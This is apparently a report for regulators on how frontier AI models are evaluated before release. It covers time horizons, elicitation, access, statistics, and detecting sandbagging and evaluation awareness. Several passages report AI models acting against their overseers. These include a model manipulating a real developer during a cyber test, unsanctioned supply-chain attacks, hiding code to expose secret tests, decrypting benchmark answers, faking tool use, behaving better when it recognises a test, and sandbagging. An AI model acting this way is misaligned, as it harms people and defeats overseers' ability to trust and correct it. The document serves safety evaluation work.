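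The best-known summary of such results is METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, training a simple image or text classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which one of METR's researchers explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The model may take far less time than that, since the horizon is based on how long the tasks take people.

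The horizon comes from fitting a curve. In a simple version, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only four hours, so anyone who quotes a horizon has to say which success rate it refers to.

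UK AISI uses the 80% version for hacking. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the institute's own set. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

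Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. UK AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. METR's timings are uncertain too. In March 2026, it suggested that correcting them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a threshold at, say, 40 hours would need to check how models perform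 on tasks near that length, because the trend among short tasks may not continue.

### When models pass every task

A set of tasks can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of them. Understanding AI describes how METR uses easy tasks to set a lower bound on a model's ability and hard tasks to set an upper bound. When a model passes almost every task, the test is saturated and no longer provides an upper bound.

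Suppose a model passes all six tasks in a set, each ten hours long. By the formula above with *b* at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would do this only about 5% of the time, so the horizon is probably longer than that. But a model with a 100-hour horizon would do it 56% of the time, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon 94% of the time. The perfect score therefore gives the evaluator very little reason to prefer an estimate of 100 hours to one of 1,000, or the reverse.

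UK AISI ran into almost exactly this problem. Its narrow cyber set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to METR (2026). By February, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March, it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours, but only five tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

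Evaluators can respond by making the test artificially harder, as UK AISI does by capping tokens. The cap lets the institute compare models over several years, but it would be a serious mistake in an approval evaluation because a well-funded attacker would not keep to it. On the cyber ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve with more.

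The other response is to write longer tasks, as METR did for its November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.6-fold in the five months that UK AISI spent on Zero Energy. A test that suits the best models when work begins may therefore be too easy by the time it is ready. That is roughly what happened with Zero Energy, which two models solved the first time the institute used it.

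But a saturated test can still tell a regulator whether a model exceeds a lower threshold. If the utility's trigger is a 10% rate of crossing to the control systems, a model that crosses every time exceeds it, however much better the model could get. Saturation is a problem when officials want to show that a model is below a higher threshold, such as the ability to defeat a well-defended network. Passing every task can't show that, and officials should not treat the absence of harder tests as evidence that the model would fail them.

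### Loss of control

A long time horizon makes loss of control more feasible, but it doesn't show that a model would do something its operators had forbidden. To test that, evaluators give the model an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, make a forbidden shortcut available and count how often the model takes it. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

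Other evidence came from tests meant to measure something else. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI made 122 runs on two cyber ranges with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs (about 8% of runs). In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5, with its safety filters off, tried to manipulate a real software developer. The agents had internet access because attackers have it too.

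This is more convincing than a simulation in that the people and systems were real. But it is a poor estimate of how often models would misbehave elsewhere, because the evaluators told them to hack and removed their safeguards. A model doing office work with its safeguards on might misbehave far less often, and 122 runs on hacking tasks can't show how much less.

The incident also led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs live before resuming most of its testing that October. On Zero Energy, the models had no internet access. That is safer, but it makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

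Counting bad actions also misses a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it tried to address this by having another AI system review the written reasoning that GPT-5 produced while working. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading, and the answers raised METR's confidence. But these checks depend on the reasoning being a faithful record and the developer's answers being accurate. An evaluator with legal power to inspect the developer's records would not have to rely as much on those answers.

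### Automated AI research

Tests of automated research start with tasks that a computer can score. METR's pre-deployment review of Claude Mythos 5.2 used one called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 at work with checkable answers, based largely on this task and on information that Anthropic provided.

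Research also requires deciding what is worth doing, which is much harder to score. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's own researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

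In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) took a similar approach with real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Staff marked the work of six models by hand, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard, automatically scored benchmarks.

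Hand-marked tasks are a better test of whether a model could replace a researcher, but the markers' taste affects the result, and a model may speed up research a great deal without meeting an employee's standard in everything. For example, a model that writes all the code and runs all the experiments could double the rate of progress even if people still choose which experiments to run.

For this reason, METR also sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed one of its researchers about Mythos 5.2. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It refers readers to a later, broader study based on much more of Anthropic's internal information. According to Newsroom America, that study found that AI might be doubling the speed of the company's progress, but the published version was heavily redacted.

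Evidence about the company's pace is therefore more useful here than any test of the model, but it also depends more on the company's cooperation. METR did the Mythos 5.2 work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. A regulator would want the right to demand the questionnaire answers and publish its own conclusions.

### Testing safeguards

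The simplest safeguard test uses a fixed set of harmful requests, many disguised with known tricks called jailbreaks, and measures the share that the system refuses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also rerun jailbreaks that worked on earlier models to check that the fixes still hold. OpenAI adds automated red-teaming, in which AI attackers search for new jailbreaks, and brings in outside testers.

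A model that refuses most disguised requests may still answer someone who keeps trying. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 of them would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts aren't independent, and one useful answer may be far from enough to carry out an attack. The developer may also notice the attempts and close the account. But a skilled attacker would not choose requests at random, and a single jailbreak that works on nearly everything would make the average irrelevant.

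Expert attackers give better evidence because they adapt to what they see. The evaluator can record how many hours they need to find a general jailbreak and whether the developer's monitoring catches them while they look. If they find one in an afternoon, the safeguards are inadequate, but two weeks without finding one doesn't prove the safeguards are adequate, because the public will include other attackers and have more time.

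A model that passes a test of its safeguards may therefore still have a dangerous capability. If a model can't carry out an attack even with its safeguards off and its tools available, stealing it won't help a thief carry out that attack. If it can, the public's protection depends on filters that someone may bypass, on staff to keep those filters running and on the company to keep the model's weights secret. Testing only the deployed product can't distinguish these cases.

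GPT-6.2 Astra shows how widely the results can differ. With its safeguards off, it broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and OpenAI rated it "Critical", the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI released it anyway, with tighter safeguards for riskier security requests. It also offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security professionals, as Thesis9 describes. A regulator could reasonably approve both versions, the public one if its filters are good and the permissive one if OpenAI vets customers well and closely monitors what they do.

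A newly published jailbreak can suddenly invalidate a finding that safeguards are adequate, whereas a finding of low capability holds until someone improves the model or finds a better way to use it. The approval should therefore name the safeguards it relies on and require the developer to keep testing them after release.

### Choosing between the formats

A regulator with little time will probably have to start with the fast tests and use the slow ones where the fast results come close to a threshold. The times below are rough estimates, except those for Zero Energy and the two uplift studies.

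| Format | Preparation | Running time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Weeks to months | Hours | Weak evidence of danger; useful for clearing a model that knows very little |
| Automated tasks | Months, if people must be timed on long tasks | Hours to days | Good for single skills; poor for whole attacks |
| Simulated network | Five months for Zero Energy | Just over five hours for the fastest run | Strong if the model gets in; a failure may come from one unrelated obstacle |
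| Expert probing | Days to weeks, once experts are available | Days to weeks | Moderate; depends on the experts |
| Uplift study with written plans | Weeks to months | Up to two days per participant in Anthropic's trial | Moderate; leaves out practical skill |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | Months | June to August in the 2025 trial | Strongest on what novices can do, but only for the models in the trial |
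| Review of a company's research records | Weeks, mostly to agree access | Weeks | Strongest for automated research, if the company shares its data |
| Expert attack on safeguards | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Strong if the attack works; limited if it fails |

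## Getting a model to show its full ability

A high score on any of these tests is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model crosses from a utility's office network to its control systems without cheating, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have written a poor prompt, left out a tool, stopped the run too early or tested a version that refuses such work. The model may even have failed on purpose. Regulators mostly have to rely on low scores, because clearing a model means concluding that its ability is below a threshold, so they need good reasons to reject these other explanations.

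### Choices that raise or lower a score

A model that strays from the task when told only to reach the control systems may succeed if the prompt also tells it to plan, keep notes and check each step. Besides its tools, the model needs software that runs its commands and returns the results, and Charnock and colleagues note that this software can significantly affect performance.

The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who ran it once would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who ran it three times would have a 34% chance of seeing only failures. The right number of attempts depends on how many the attacker would get. If a utility's staff lock intruders out after one failure, the attacker has one attempt, and the average success rate is the relevant figure.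 An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the network can try a hundred times and use whatever worked, so the evaluator needs to know whether the model ever succeeds.

A small computing budget, such as UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, can hide an ability completely. The effect of a larger budget probably varies a great deal between tasks, so it would be better to run the main test at several budgets and report every result. If a model crosses to the control systems in 2% of attempts, then 4% and 8% as the budget doubles twice, another doubling could well take it past the 10% trigger. A report that gave only the 2% figure would be badly misleading.

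The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples. Safety training may have taught the model not to reveal something it learned earlier, and there may be no prompt that brings it out. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues think fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on ability. But fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. If an evaluator trains a model on hundreds of worked examples of crossing into control systems, a good score afterwards may show only what the model learned from those examples. This matters less if the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers could do the same training.

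Because safeguards can hide an ability, misuse tests also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. On a test of its ability to run political influence campaigns, that version scored within the range for one of Anthropic's harmful manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

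Too much elicitation can produce a false alarm, for instance if the evaluator gives hints that no real attacker would have. A model can also inflate its own score by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, which is better access than outside evaluators usually get. METR still found that its time-horizon measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting those runs as successes would overstate the model's ability, but counting them as failures might understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. The evaluator should rerun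 such tasks with the loophole closed.

### What each level of access allows

An evaluator can make these choices only if the developer permits them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model and treat information about the model separately. The table shows roughly what each adds.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Test with the filters and usage limits on | Very little, since a filter may have caused the failure |
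| Queries before release ("black-box") | Switch off filters, use a version without refusals, read the model's reasoning | Refusals and filters as the cause of a low score |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Fine-tune the model, see the probability it gives each possible answer | Abilities that modest extra training would bring out |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity, train it in any way | Some hidden abilities that never appear in its answers |
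| Internal records | Compare results with the developer's own tests, training data and safety measures | Large gaps between the evaluator's results and what the developer already knows |

An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can often read off how likely it is to give the right one, instead of asking the same question a thousand times and counting the right answers. Full internal access is even more powerful, but it can't prove that an ability is absent, because nobody can yet look at a model's weights and list everything it can do.

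Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to infer details of its design, and that notes on how to get past its filters would help attackers if they leaked. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run their methods through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal access may suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Approval evaluations fit that description, so a law that guaranteed only the right to query the model would probably give the regulator too little access.

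METR's work on Anthropic's models gives some idea of how much access matters. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 by querying it, with a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's ability quickly, but concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic judged that the model was speeding up the company's research in line with existing trends, and reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment.

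METR then got much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. The evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, before Mythos 5.1 came out, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The September and November assessments addressed somewhat different questions, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But an evaluator with only queries and a questionnaire would have had little chance of reaching the later conclusion.

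With access to internal records, an evaluator can also make stronger claims about what a company's AI agents can't do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could run without the company's permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. METR concluded that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation. It said it could reach this conclusion without the caveats of earlier projects because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

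The evaluator may not be able to show others the evidence it saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government evaluator could at least show the full version to the officials who decide on approval.

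### When a model recognises the test

Even with every kind of access, an evaluator may see behaviour caused by the test itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worried in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates might be low because the model was aware of being tested. In 2026, Apollo decided not to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how easy tests are to recognise. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or ordinary use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from ordinary use. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce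 a file called "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. In the same study, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in between 1.2% and 26.8% of its runs on two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of conversations in ordinary use. These figures count only what the model wrote down, so they may miss cases where it noticed but didn't say so.

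Anthropic looks for those cases in the model's internal activity. An AI judge scores each record from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a high score means that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Mythos 5.2 got a high score on 43% of its records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because a regulator can't work out from the 43% figure alone how to correct the audit's results.

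*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a score can fall sharply because a model recognises a test, with no change in how it behaves elsewhere. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a different task, where the shortcut came from a real flaw in the test.

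Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. The evaluator will see a rate of 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%), about a fifth of the real one. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of 1.9%. To get closer to 10%, the evaluator has to make the tests harder to recognise or work out which runs the model recognised and exclude them.

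Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. An evaluator can't assume that a model's true ability is higher than its score, because the direction of the error depends on what the model does once it recognises the test.

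This effect is hard to separate from real improvement. After the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer, both Anthropic and UK AISI found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Either would improve test scores, but they would lead to different behavior in real use, and a regulator deciding before release has little evidence of that behavior.

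### Detecting sandbagging

A model may take fewer shortcuts in a test than in normal use, which makes its tendencies look better than they are. Sandbagging, which means a model performing below its ability, is probably more dangerous for an approval evaluation because so many decisions begin with a finding that the model can't do something. A model can sandbag without a long-term plan, since it might, for instance, have learned in training that it gets better results by appearing weak at certain tasks.

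Evaluators mainly look for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the pattern of its scores. Reading the reasoning is the easiest method, and it works well if the model writes that it intends to fail. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning's contents and at completing secret side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Examining internal activity doesn't rely on what the model writes, but evaluators still have to interpret the activity correctly.

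If a model is excellent at programming but surprisingly bad at finding flaws in programs, the evaluator should investigate whether the low score understates its ability. Fine-tuning can help distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that isn't showing it. If the score jumps after a little training on correct answers, that suggests the model already had the ability, and it may have been refusing or may have misunderstood the format.

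Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging if it happened. If it caught one case in five, it would have an 80% chance of missing a single case and an 11% chance of missing all ten if there were ten. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate by training a model to underperform and measuring how often their methods detect it. The estimate is likely to be too high, because a model trained to fail may do so more clumsily than one that learned to on its own. A regulator should ask for the catch rate alongside any claim that no sandbagging was found.

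### Simulating a deployment

The OpenAI study also tested a way to make evaluations look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation between a user and an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The new model sees a real request in context, with few of the clues that give away an artificial test. An automated audit first searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then grades them for known kinds, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is in use, they check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

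They applied this to four releases of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although the method included a change they made after that model's release. They analysed the three earlier releases retrospectively.

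Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual method, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The audit would also have caught this behaviour before the model's release.

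Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was that the simulated setup differed from the real one, and the researchers say they have since fixed what they think was the main fault. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

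On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, whereas the rates in conventional alignment tests were often hundreds of times higher. A forecast from simulated conversations is therefore much less likely to describe only how the model behaves when it notices a test.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because they read files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent. When the simulating model had only basic information, a judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This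 rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, among other aids.

An outside evaluator would usually lack these private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 with recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. These forecasts are useful but weak, so a regulator would do better with a legal right to have the developer run the simulation on recent conversations under supervision.

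OpenAI now uses the method in its reviews before release. For an approval evaluation, it is a good supplement to capability tests but can't replace them, mainly because it measures how a model behaves with ordinary users. Very few of them are trying to attack a utility, so the method provides almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone who is. It can also easily miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. And if the new model has tools or abilities that the old one lacked, the old conversations won't include situations in which people use them.

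### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It acknowledged that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believed. It also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber tests. A year earlier, it had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

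That October, three METR staff reviewed the argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

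The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. A deeper investigation might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker than they looked.

If METR is right, the reassurance will stop holding as models improve, and the company would then need the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found inadequate in 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

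The argument from limited capabilities is also somewhat circular. It treats a model as safe partly because the model is bad at deceiving its overseers, but the evidence for this includes tests that a good deceiver could fail on purpose. This matters less for weaker models, because sandbagging convincingly takes considerable skill. The model has to recognise which tests matter, fail them by a believable amount, keep its scores consistent across versions and leave no sign in its reasoning. In 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that models could do all of this reliably, but that doubt will become harder to justify as they get better at recognising tests and controlling their reasoning.

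### Conclusions that survive deliberate underperformance

If GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into a network during a test, it has shown that it can do so, and if it was holding back, it may be capable of more. A regulator can therefore rely on a test result that puts a model above a threshold, provided that someone has checked for cheating.

A low score is more convincing the less it depends on the model's cooperation. Failure with one prompt is very little evidence. The evidence is considerably stronger if the model still fails after fine-tuning, with a generous budget and no sign of sandbagging in its internal activity. It is stronger still if the developer's staff have used the model heavily for related work, where a hidden ability would have been useful, and have seen nothing surprising. Evaluators who work inside the company could check this more easily.

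Test recognition undermines alignment results most, because a model could pass by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Comparisons between models can also be misleading. For example, Fable 5.2 might look much more honest than Fable 5.1 partly because it is better at recognising benchmarks.

Some safeguards work regardless of how capable or honest the model is. For example, securing the weights against outside thieves doesn't require the model to report its abilities accurately, and human attackers can test that security. If evaluators can't rule out a dangerous ability, it is prudent to assume the model has it and ask whether such safeguards would be enough. Developers may then have to pay for protections that turn out to be unnecessary, which gives them a good reason to offer the access that would make a low score more credible.

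In a LessWrong post, Joey KL proposes adding gradual deployment as a further layer of assurance, because evaluators learn more from real use than from tests that models can recognise. A regulator could clear a model for a few thousand customers, examine the records and then decide on wider release. Any harm during that stage would be real, so this approach is much better suited to checking how often a model misbehaves in small ways than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

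## How much a test result proves

If a model tries ten times to cross from a utility's office network to its control systems and fails every time, it may still be capable of it. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average would fail ten in a row 35% of the time, and one that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would do so about 6% of the time.

### What a run of failures rules out

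When a model fails every attempt at a task, evaluators usually report a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the failures. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails all *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
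| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, a 2026 paper on such bounds, describes the same problem with new treatments, where safety claims often rest on side effects that nobody has yet observed. The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test.

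The utility's trigger was a 10% crossing rate, so the evaluator needs 29 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 10%. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 46 attempts in total. The same arithmetic gives a lower bound from successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 completed runs, so the lower bound on its true success rate there is 78%.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. The rise from three successes in ten to six in ten between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about 26% of such comparisons.

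Detecting rare failures takes far more attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review had 2,100 prompts, and a model with a 0.1% rate would have a 12% chance of giving no harmful responses to any of them. For harms much rarer than one in 100,000, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. This is a bigger problem for tests of safeguards and misbehaviour than for capability tests, where a threshold like the utility's 10% is practical to test.

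Testing for several dangers raises the chance of a mistake. If a model were exactly at the limit for ten unrelated dangers, and the evaluator accepted a 5% chance of error on each, the evaluator would wrongly clear the model on at least one danger about 40% of the time. Cutting the chance of error on each danger to 0.5% would bring the total back to about 5%, but with a 1% limit, each danger would then require 528 clean attempts instead of 299.

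### Repeated attempts and new tasks

These figures assume that every attempt is independent. Suppose the evaluator builds 30 simulated utility networks, gives the model ten attempts at each and sees 300 failures. If one network requires a trick that the model doesn't know, the model will probably fail there all ten times. The evaluator then learns very little about that network from the last nine failures, and even less about the other 29 or a real one.

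A standard correction divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

| Correlation between attempts at one network | What 300 attempts are worth | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
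| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula for the bound gives only an approximation. A more awkward problem is that 300 failures provide no information about the correlation, because the results don't vary. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from similar models that sometimes succeed, or assume the worst and count the 300 failures as 30.

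For average scores, the equivalent correction is a clustered standard error, which allows for related questions. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of questions, and the 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without this correction. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. It almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on a third test. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the correction for each test.

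Without a margin of error, an ordinary fluctuation in scores can look like progress. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for calculating this margin, the same model's score can change between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends comparing models question by question on the same set, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. A regulator could use this method to decide whether an updated model has improved enough to need a new review.

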